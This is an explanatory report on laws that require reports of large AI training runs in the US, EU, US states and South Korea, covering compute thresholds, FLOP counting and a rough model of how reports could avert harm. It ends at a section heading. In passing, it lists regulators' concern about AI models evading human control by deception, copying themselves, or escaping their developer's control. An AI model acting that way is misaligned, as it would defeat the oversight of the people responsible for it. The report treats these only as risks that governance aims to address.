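# How reporting requirements for large AI training runs are expected to reduce risk

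## What the reporting rules are and which risks they target

Reporting requirements for large AI training runs legally require companies to tell a government when they are training, or plan to train, an AI model with more than a set amount of computation. The United States introduced such a requirement in October 2023 and dropped it in January 2025. The European Union has one in force. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that instead use a similar threshold to decide which companies must publish safety documents and report accidents. South Korea's law falls between these two approaches.

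Reporting rules are meant to tell officials about a powerful model early enough that they can address its dangers before many people are using it. A report helps only if the rule covers the runs that matter, developers report them honestly, someone would notice an unreported run, and the officials who get the report understand it and can act in time.

### Training runs and how to count them

The AI models these rules cover are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random. During a training run, a computer feeds the model a piece of data, usually text, measures how far the model's output is from the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with more data for weeks or months. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that drafted the American reporting rule, defined a training run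 as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power" in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The definition includes fine-tuning, the later rounds of training in which developers adjust a model's behaviour, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer.

Lawmakers measure the size of a run in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as a multiplication or an addition. When a model processes a piece of data, the computer multiplies numbers by weights and adds up the results, and BIS followed the industry in counting each multiply-and-add as two operations. A common rule of thumb comes from the same convention. Running one token (a word or piece of a word) through the model takes about two operations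 per parameter, and working out how to correct the weights takes about four more, so

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens.

Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A compute threshold is the number of operations above which a legal duty applies. The European threshold of 10^25 is a tenth of the American threshold of 10^26.

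FLOP here means the total number of operations in a training run. It is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Even *Toward a Federal Framework*, a detailed comparison of these laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, mistakenly describes the thresholds as operations "per second". Chip speed does help explain why large runs are so conspicuous. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second in the number format common for training, so a single H100 would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26.

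Developers train a large model on many chips wired closely together. BIS proposed making companies report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s. Such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days at full speed, but a month is more realistic because real training runs well below full speed. The chips alone would draw about 70 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes, and cost about $3 billion at around $30,000 each. A company can instead rent the machines or use fewer of them for longer, but the computing would still be expensive. SB 1047, an earlier California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, paired the 10^26 threshold with a computing cost of at least $100 million.

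Only a few companies make frontier training runs, each once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a 2025 paper on institutions for governing AI. BIS estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. By May 2026, according to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 operations (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The count of three is probably too low, because Epoch works from outside estimates and can only place a model above 10^26 if enough is known about how the developer trained it. Part of the case for reporting is that outsiders have to rely on such estimates.

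Some reportable training runs may be hard to notice. Developers are getting better at training one model across scattered hardware, which is the subject of *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). The lowest threshold in the American order, 10^23 operations for certain biological models, also covered runs too small to be conspicuous, since a thousand H100s could finish a run of that size in a few days.

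### The risks the rules name

The 2023 US Executive Order 14110 targeted "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as broadly applicable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets, and evading human control by deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from accessing these abilities.

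BIS also wanted the results of developers' own red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. The risks it listed included biological weapons, software exploits, the use of a model to influence real or virtual events, and the chance that a model might copy or spread itself.

The reporting rules also target theft. A trained model is a file of weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model without having paid for the training run. The order therefore required companies to tell the government who owned and held a covered model's weights and how they protected them, physically and against hackers.

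A good part of BIS's reasoning also concerned military supply. The agency collected its information under the Defense Production Act, which is meant to ensure that American industry can support national defence. BIS argued in its notice that the government needed to know which companies were building these models and whether the models were reliable enough to use in military equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the press release for the proposal, likewise combines this aim with concern about misuse. It describes a survey of defence-relevant capabilities and lists tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons as examples of what developers would report.

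The state laws define their target more tightly. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three statutes, sets out the shared definition of "catastrophic risk". It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed type:

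- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Harm from information already public in similar form doesn't count. The European Union's law covers a wider range of risks under the term "systemic risk". CSIS notes that the accompanying code of practice adds dangers to society at large, such as mass manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

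All of these reflect a concern about timing. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and sometimes only after releasing it. Until recently, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, governments learned of a new leading model when its developer announced it publicly, unless the company had chosen to tell them sooner. Officials cannot write a rule that applies to a capability nobody has measured yet. Lawmakers settled on the amount of computation mainly because a developer can work it out before training starts.

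The cyber risk is no longer hypothetical. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. According to CSIS, this led the White House, which had opposed AI regulation, to consider reviewing such models before release, though the order it issued in June made participation voluntary.

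### The American order and the rule that never became final

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing dual-use foundation models or showed an intent to develop one. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a sufficiently large computing cluster also had to report the cluster, its location and its total computing power. The order set the threshold for models at 10^26 training operations, but lowered it to 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, which record the order of the units in DNA or proteins. A specialised biological model could therefore fall under the order with a thousandth of the training operations required for a general-purpose model.

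To carry out the order, BIS sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September 2024 it proposed replacing this one-off survey with a standing rule that would require quarterly notices covering current runs and those planned for the following six months. The proposal applied only to the general threshold of 10^26, since BIS meant to cover the biological models in a separate survey. BIS said that this threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" at the time, and the rule was meant for the next generation of models.

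BIS took public comments until October 11, 2024, but had not issued a final rule when President Trump took office and revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Three days later he signed a replacement directing agencies to revise or rescind policies made under the revoked order. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the July 2025 AI Action Plan lists actions for federal agencies but places no binding obligations on developers.

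The status of the proposed rule is less clear. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reports that the Commerce Department's spring 2025 regulatory agenda still listed it among the rules at the final stage. The listing probably means little, because agencies carry old entries forward from one agenda to the next, and the same list included a rule to rescind another of the Biden administration's AI measures. There is no sign that BIS ever issued the reporting rule in final form or formally withdrew it. The rule is effectively dead, because it was proposed to carry out the revoked order and cited that order as part of its legal authority.

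The United States therefore appears to have required notice of training runs only once, in the January 2024 survey. BIS treated the answers as confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how well the survey worked.

### Notice of a run and duties to publish

Not all of the remaining laws do what the American order did, though people often describe them that way because they use the same unit and in several cases the same number. Some require notice of a run, meaning that the developer must tell a government that a particular training run is planned, under way or finished. Others use the amount of computation only to determine which companies must publish safety documents and report incidents, and don't require anyone to tell officials about the run itself.

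Suppose a company starts a run of 2 × 10^26 operations in January, finishes in May, uses the model internally over the summer and releases it in October. Under the BIS proposal, the company would have told the government about the run before it began. Under European law, if the company plans to sell the model in Europe, it must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the run will cross 10^25 operations. In California, the company must publish a report on the model before the October release, but it doesn't have to tell the state in January that training has started.

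| Rule | Trigger (operations) | What the developer must do | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26; more than 10^23 for mainly biological sequence data | Give notice of current and planned runs, and of large clusters | Revoked January 20, 2025 |
| BIS proposed rule | More than 10^26 | Give the same notice every quarter | Proposed September 2024; no final rule |
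| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | More than 10^25 | Notify the European Commission within two weeks | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Publish safety documents, report incidents | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | As in California, and register with the state | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | As in New York, with a yearly outside audit | Takes effect January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |
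| South Korea AI Basic Act, Article 32 | At least 10^26, plus two further criteria | Submit risk-management results to the science ministry | In force since January 22, 2026, with a grace period |

Of these duties to give notice of a run, only Europe's is in force. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on the limits of such thresholds, calls this the most concrete threshold regime now operating. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the official online text as amended up to July 2026, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". On a plain reading, the duty will often apply before training starts, because a company has to reserve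 chips and budget in advance and so will know that the run will cross the threshold.

A provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission may reject the argument. It may also classify a model as posing systemic risk even if nobody notified it of the model or the model is below the threshold, and it must publish a list of the models with this classification. Providers of smaller general-purpose models, from about 10^23 operations, have only basic duties on technical documentation and copyright.

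California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or has begun to. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report before deploying such a model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework describing how they identify and limit catastrophic risks. A company can therefore be covered from the day it starts a training run without having to announce the run. This was partly deliberate. SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor, would have required safety protocols before initial training began, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes how the legislature replaced that requirement with duties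 at the point of deployment.

New York and Illinois followed California closely, using the same compute and revenue thresholds. Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the law gives rule-making power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois enacted its law on July 6, 2026 and became the first state to require yearly audits by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Both states also require large developers to register by filing a statement with a state agency. In Illinois, the statement covers the company's identity, addresses, ownership and contact persons, so it shows that the company trains models at this scale but not what it is currently training.

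Illinois requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every quarter, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, meaning the use of a model inside the company that built it. This is the closest the state comes to requiring notice of a training run. Officials could receive the summary months before a model's release, earlier than under any other Illinois requirement that Latham & Watkins list. But the summary covers a model that staff are already using, so the training run is usually over by then.

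South Korea's AI Basic Act is harder to classify. Many of its duties fall on providers of generative AI and of "high-impact" AI, such as systems that screen job or loan applicants, regardless of how much computation was used in training. A separate article covers large-scale AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^26 operations that also use cutting-edge technology and are likely to have a broad and significant effect on fundamental rights. According to *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), by the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, the companies behind such systems must send the science ministry the results of their work to identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's whole life, along with details of how they manage risk. The government therefore receives information directly about a particular system, but that information is about risk management, and the firm's summary does not tie the submission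 to the start of a training run. For at least the first year, the ministry is generally holding off on investigations and fines, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

A draft Chinese AI law and bills in other American states also use compute thresholds, but none has taken effect. So for now, a developer that starts a training run of 10^26 operations in the United States and does not plan to offer the model in Europe does not have to tell any of the governments in the table that the run has started.

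## How a report is supposed to reduce risk

Reporting a training run gives the government information but does not in itself make the model less dangerous. Proponents of reporting have mostly acknowledged this, but they differ in how many of the steps between a report and a prevented harm they try to explain.

### From a training run to an averted harm

Suppose a developer is about to train a model that will turn out to give novices real help in making a biological weapon. A reporting requirement lets the government prevent the harm only if five conditions hold:

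1. The rule has to cover the run, which means that the run exceeds the threshold and the developer falls under the government's jurisdiction.
2. Officials have to learn of the run, either because the developer reports it truthfully or because someone else finds it.
3. Officials have to recognise the danger, which takes information that reveals it and staff who can interpret that information.
4. They have to act before the harm happens, so they need a suitable legal power and enough time to use it.
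5. The action has to work, which it won't if, for example, someone has already copied the weights.

The procedure that BIS proposed in 2024 shows how the middle of this chain might work. Under the proposal, published in the Federal Register, a company would email BIS by April 15 about any covered run it planned before October 15. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete any answer that BIS found incomplete, and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. The questions would ask for the results of red-team tests, among other things, but a company that hadn't trained the model yet would have no results to send. BIS would learn from the April email only which company to watch, and would have to wait for a later quarter's answers to see any sign of danger.

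The BIS text describes no step after the questions. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) adds one. After a developer reports new cyber or biological capabilities, national security experts in government propose more tests or other measures. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* gives the most complete version, in which notice of a run is the first stage of a much stricter set of rules. Developers would later have to submit a risk assessment before training, and might eventually need a regulator's approval to start. The government would halt runs that broke the rules, including the duty to give notice, and regulators could block the release of a model that did badly in independent tests.

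Reporting might also reduce risk even if officials do nothing. A developer that expects to hand over its test results may test more thoroughly and guard its weights better. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, thought the American order pushed companies to do this even though it only required them to report such measures, because a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible. The calculation below leaves out this second route because it doesn't depend on officials' judgement or action.

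### A rough calculation

Take one dangerous run and ask how likely the government is to avert the harm. Treating timely action and effective action as a single step, the probability is

P(harm averted) = P(rule covers the run) × P(officials learn of it) × P(they recognise the danger) × P(they act in time and effectively),

where each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded. Nobody has measured any of these. With numbers chosen purely for illustration,

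0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.108, or about 0.11.

Out of 1,000 dangerous runs, the rule covers 800. Officials learn of 720 of these, recognise the danger in 360, and avert the harm in 108. They therefore fail to avert the harm in about nine in ten dangerous runs, even though they learn of most of them.

The table shows what happens if the government improves one link by 0.1 and leaves the others alone.

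| Improvement | Probability of averting the harm |
|---|---|
| None | 0.108 |
| Coverage, from 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.122 |
| Learning of the run, from 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.120 |
| Recognising the danger, from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.130 |
| Acting in time and effectively, from 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.144 |

Improving the weakest link gives the largest gain because an extra 0.1 raises a probability of 0.3 by a third, but one of 0.9 by only a ninth. Perfect coverage and perfect reporting together would bring the product to 0.15. Even if the first three links were perfect, the product could not exceed 0.3. If officials have no power to act, the last factor is zero and so is the product, however good the reports are.

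The weakest link may not be the best one for a government to work on, since an improvement of 0.1 may be much harder to achieve at one link than at another. Lawmakers can change coverage by rewriting a definition, but recognition and action depend on expert staff and legal powers, which a reporting rule doesn't create by itself.

### Where the formula misleads

The multiplication is valid only if each number describes dangerous runs specifically. Using the average for all runs will usually make the result too optimistic, because a developer with something to hide is less likely to report.

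If developers report 90 of 100 covered runs, but only five of the ten dangerous ones, the overall reporting rate is 0.9 while the rate for dangerous runs is 0.5. The probability of averting harm then drops from 0.108 to 0.06. This effect may be fairly weak for a notice sent before training, because the developer doesn't yet know what the model will be able to do. It is likely to be stronger for later test results, where it would show up as a failure to recognise the danger.

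Officials can learn of a run because the developer reports it or because investigators find it. If developers report 80% of dangerous runs and investigators find half of the rest, officials learn of 90% in total. But when investigators find a run, officials have no test results for it and probably learn of it late, so the later steps are less likely to succeed.

Giving a government the power to halt training runs improves its chance of acting effectively on a report, but also gives developers a stronger reason not to report. Whether this raises the overall probability that reporting reduces risk depends on how likely the government is to catch and punish developers who don't report.

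Finally, the formula overstates the benefits of reports and leaves out the damage they can do. Some developers would have noticed and fixed the problem themselves, so some of the harms averted after a report would have been averted without it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a regulator holding every developer's reports would be a "uniquely attractive target" for commercial and foreign spies. If the reports revealed how to build more capable models, a leak could spread the capabilities the rule was meant to control. BIS evidently had a similar worry, since it called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it.

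### Where the idea came from

Before governments asked companies for reports, Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, proposed that governments develop their own ability to measure what AI systems can do and how people use them. Jess Whittlestone worked at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk and Jack Clark at Anthropic. They complained that AI kept catching officials off guard. Facial recognition and deepfakes, for example, had spread through society before governments decided how to respond, although the underlying research had been public for years.

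Most of the information they wanted was therefore already available in research papers, scores on standard tests, and the behaviour of products that anyone could buy. They said they were not asking for privileged access to companies' internal information. They mentioned compute as one of several possible early warnings. Language models trained with more computation tend to have more potential for both benefit and harm, so officials could track where companies use large amounts of it to learn who was likely to build a highly capable system next.

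That approach works best when developers publish what they do. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes the industry's shift from very open research before 2020 to much more selective disclosure. Compulsory reporting is partly an attempt to recover information that companies used to publish.

Whittlestone and Clark also warned that their own proposal could fail if a government set up a measurement body that "doesn't quite connect to the right parts of government" and so never influenced a decision. They recommended starting with small projects whose results a particular office already wanted. A reporting rule could easily have the same problem, which would appear in the calculation above as a low probability that a correct diagnosis leads to action.

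*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, treats compulsory disclosure as one part of a larger system. It proposes safety standards for the most capable models, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and ways to make developers comply. Regulators could get their information from voluntary disclosure, compulsory reports, audits or protected whistleblowers. They could enforce the standards with fines or, for the highest-risk activities only, licences, which could require a developer to assess the risks before starting a new training run. One of the paper's precedents is the American programme for dangerous pathogens and toxins. Most people who hold these must register with the government, follow handling rules, pass security assessments and accept inspections. Executive Order 14110, issued a few months after the paper, resembled only the registration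 part of that programme.

Sastry and colleagues gave the most general argument for collecting the information, which is that a government can penalise a company for breaking a safety law only if it knows that the company broke it. They thought that if regulators could trust the reports and combined them with tools such as outside audits, they could eventually be confident that nobody was developing an excessively risky system. The paper also describes a use for reports after something has gone wrong. If investigators could trace a harmful output to a particular model, they could work with the company that owns the computers to shut the model down and identify who had deployed it. Limiting a harm that has already begun requires less foresight from officials than preventing it.

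Heim and Koessler called a compute threshold an "initial filter". Training compute is easy to measure but only a crude guide to risk, so regulators should use it to decide which models deserve a closer look, but generally not which safeguards a model needs. Tests of what the model can do should determine those, and a developer whose model proved safe could drop its precautions. They compared this with the way the US Environmental Protection Agency screens contaminated sites, where a full ecological assessment takes place only if the concentration of a pollutant exceeds a set level. On this view, it is acceptable for the threshold to pick up some harmless models because a report takes little effort, but the approach depends heavily on someone carrying out the closer look.

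According to Kolt and colleagues, a government body that receives reports must be able to keep the information secure, have the expertise to draw conclusions from it, have the resources and legal authority to respond, and be independent enough to respond impartially. They described this combination as new for governments and said it would take considerable time and talent to develop.

More recent papers make the same basic argument. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed, and that governments should at least require reports on capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) extends the argument to models that companies use only in-house. Users, researchers and journalists generate information about a released model, but if a model stays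 internal, the public learns only what the company chooses to disclose.

The agreement among these papers is weaker evidence than it looks, because a fairly small group of people wrote them. Anderljung and Lennart Heim each worked on three, and several of the other authors were employed by OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The papers are also arguments about what reporting could achieve, since no reporting system had run long enough when they were written to show whether it prevented harm.

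### Stopping a run or informing the next law

The steps described so far end with officials taking action on a particular model. Many supporters of reporting instead want it to give policymakers the evidence they need to write better rules later.

Casper and colleagues defend this aim by distinguishing rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is the first kind of rule and a compulsory nutrition label is the second. They accept that ignorance about AI's risks can justify postponing a ban, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt labels and registers sooner, since these produce the missing knowledge. They expect that, at worst, requiring developers to register every model above a compute threshold would make some companies do unnecessary paperwork.

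The paperwork is probably light. BIS estimated that its survey would take respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if there are 15 of them. But espionage is also a concern, and a register that recorded only a model's existence and size would be much safer to keep than one full of technical detail.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes the same approach. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, commissioned it in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, and it was published in June 2025. It describes the science of evaluating AI as immature and recommends "evidence-generating policy" so that later decisions can be better informed. It takes no position on any particular bill, but says lawmakers should decide what a rule is for before choosing a threshold to suit it. SB 53 followed in September 2025, and Brookings'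 *What is California's AI safety law* similarly describes it as a law that starts with transparency and builds the evidence for future regulation.

Casper and colleagues had sharply criticised an earlier essay, also led by Rishi Bommasani, which held that highly committal AI policy should meet a high standard of evidence. Yet both groups ended up in favour of making developers disclose more. People who disagree about AI's dangers can support reporting because it commits the government to so little, which is also a drawback for anyone who hopes that a report will stop a dangerous run.

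How useful a report is depends on its purpose. To stop a particular release, officials need the information beforehand, and missing a single dangerous model can be disastrous. Someone gathering evidence for a future law doesn't need the power to stop a release and can use a report that arrives a year late. They can also tolerate gaps, as long as the missing models aren't systematically the worst ones.

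But reports used as evidence for a new law reduce risk only if officials can make sense of them, lawmakers find them persuasive and pass the law, and the law works. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), notes that updating a federal law can take years even when people generally agree on the change. If an update took three years, and each leading developer trained one or two frontier models a year, the new law would be based on evidence from models three to six generations old. ARI therefore wanted any federal law to let experts in government plan for and respond to an imminent catastrophe, since learning of one is of little use to an agency that can't act quickly.

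Lawmakers don't always say whether reports are meant to help the government act or to provide evidence. Supporters of *California SB 53* (2025) praise it mainly as a source of evidence, but the law's findings emphasize action, stating that prompt incident reports let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge.

Gathering evidence may also make companies less forthcoming. Some worry that what companies disclose now will be used to justify restrictions later. Casper and colleagues reply that if this happens, it will be because policymakers found the information persuasive, which is how a democracy ought to work. That is a fair reply, but companies still have an incentive to disclose as little as they can.

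### What BIS wanted the information for

The American rule also had a purpose that fits neither aim very well. BIS justified it largely as a study of the defence industrial base, the companies that supply the military. It explained in the Federal Register that manufacturers already used AI to make aircraft and missile launchers more accurate, clean up satellite and radar signals, and detect cyberattacks faster. Dual-use foundation models might improve all of these, and knowing how many American companies were building them would help the government decide whether to act "to stimulate development" of more.

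Even the red-team results, BIS said, would help the government decide whether to invest in the defence industrial base to counteract any dangerous capabilities or ensure there were safeguards against theft and misuse. The proposed rule contains no procedure for telling a developer to delay a run, change a model or hold back a release.

BIS probably described its survey as an industry study largely because the Defense Production Act expressly authorises the government to collect information for such studies. Public descriptions of the rule's purpose were broader. The rule set no standards for a model to meet, but the trade publication WorldECR (2024) reported that it aimed to ensure that AI met "rigorous safety and reliability standards".

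The BIS survey would have given federal officials regular information on who was training which models, along with test results they could not get elsewhere. People outside the government would have learned little from it because the answers were confidential.

The BIS rule was incomplete as a way of stopping a dangerous run. The agency would have collected red-team results to study military supply, so it might not have treated alarming results as a reason to intervene. For example, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws is a hazard to the public, but the armed forces would also like to have it. If BIS had received a report of such a model, the rule would have allowed it to ask more questions, but it would have needed some other legal power to give the developer an order.

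## Whether a compute threshold picks out the dangerous runs

The 0.8 chance used in the calculation above, that a reporting rule covers a dangerous run, was chosen for illustration. The real figure depends on how closely the amount of computation used in training tracks what a model can do. If a dangerous model is trained with less computation than the threshold, the rule doesn't require a report, and the later steps don't happen.

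### Two ways to count the operations

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 with enough technical detail for outsiders to work out its training compute. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25.

This is nearly four times the European threshold and well under half the American one. Epoch AI lists the same figure.

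The other method starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time,

where utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. Suppose a developer has 16,000 H100s, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second, and runs them at 40% utilisation. They perform 6.4 × 10^18 operations per second and take about 69 days to reach Llama's total. Someone who knows about the data centre but not the model can use this method, though they usually have to guess the utilisation. If it was really 30%, the true total is a quarter lower.

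*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compared 23 pairs of estimates from the two methods and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers report both numbers and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. For Llama the choice makes no difference. But if a model is estimated at 8 × 10^24 from its parameters and 1.1 × 10^25 from its hardware, only the second figure is over the European threshold, and the geometric mean of about 9.4 × 10^24 is just under it. Erben and colleagues think errors of this size are tolerable because lawmakers set thresholds in factors of ten.

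### Which work counts as training

Which work the law includes matters more. Developers begin with pre-training, the long phase in which the model learns from an enormous amount of text. They then fine-tune the model on chosen examples and often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and software rewards good attempts.

A recital of the EU AI Act counts all computation meant to improve the model before deployment, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material written by another model). As a rule of thumb in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider with its own duties if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. California's SB 53 counts the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification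 by the developer, but doesn't mention synthetic data.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler argued for counting only pre-training compute. They reasoned that the research linking compute to performance was about pre-training, and that downstream companies fine-tune the same model so often that remeasuring compute each time would be impractical. Fine-tuning also used little compute, usually around 1% of the pre-training amount and at most about 14% among the large models they knew of. Erben and colleagues similarly guess that Llama's supervised fine-tuning took about 3.5 × 10^23 operations, or 1% of its pre-training compute.

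The argument soon became outdated. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 after pre-training. Their study, which Heim also co-wrote, recommends counting by default all computation that directly changes the final model's parameters, along with any that produces training material tailored to the model's current state. Developers would not have to track smaller items in detail if together they made up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asked. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that they would probably have recommended something different a year earlier.

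Reinforcement learning also makes the simple formula less reliable. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If a model generates ten tokens for every one it learns from, the total is about 26 operations per parameter for each token it learns from, and a developer who counts only the learning will report less than a quarter of that. A count based on hardware would normally include the operations used for generation.

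### Why lawmakers chose computation

The best argument for a compute threshold is that larger training runs have fairly reliably produced better models. As developers increase computation, parameters and data together, a model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. An Epoch AI analysis of 231 language models, which Erben and colleagues reproduce, shows this pattern.

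Specific dangerous abilities are harder to predict from compute than general ability. Erben and colleagues report that compute is only weakly correlated with average scores across many tasks and doesn't reliably predict the score on any particular one. Pistillo and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, give an example from the development of GPT-3. The smaller versions could hardly do arithmetic, but performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, but that is the right way to score many dangers. A model that gets most of the steps in making a pathogen right may be of little use to a novice, while one that gets every step right may be very dangerous. Officials who know that a run will use 10^26 operations can infer that the model will probably be good at many things, but not whether it will get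 every one of those steps right.

The other advantages are practical. Developers can work out the total computation before training, and the company that rents out the chips can check the figure, at least roughly, without seeing the model. A developer who cuts computation to stay under the threshold will usually get a weaker model, which discourages evasion. Because large runs cost millions of dollars, university groups and most small companies never come near the threshold.

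Heim and Koessler compared compute with alternatives such as direct estimates of risk and tests of capability. They accept that these two are closer to what regulators care about, but regulators can't use either to decide who has to report a run that hasn't started.

### How far the line has drifted

A fixed threshold corresponds to a higher level of capability each year, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Pistillo and colleagues cite research finding that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every nine months, which amounts to a tenfold reduction in two and a half years. At that rate, a model that required 10^26 operations in October 2023, the month of the American order, would require about 5 × 10^24 in December 2026, half the European threshold. The estimate predates the recent reasoning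 models, so the current rate could well be different.

The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing by a factor of four or five a year, so more models exceed any fixed threshold. At the same time, models with the capabilities that originally worried lawmakers increasingly fall below it.

Nobody has an exact count of the models above each threshold. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has 33 models at or above 10^25 operations, from twelve developers, and another 22 that might belong there. Only two have estimates above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Yet the May 2026 count that CSIS reported has only about 18 models. The mid-2025 list may be longer because it includes guesses, since Epoch rated only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision and labelled ten as speculative.

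When developers publish too little for a direct calculation, Epoch often estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. When Epoch checked this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. Such errors can change whether a model appears to cross a legal threshold. For example, the mid-2025 list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, while the later count places it above 10^26.

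The number of models above these thresholds is likely to grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its cautious and aggressive scenarios for the start of 2027 gave 10 and 80. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Epoch counts a base model and its fine-tuned versions as one, so a law that treats each version separately would cover more models.

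### Capable models below the line

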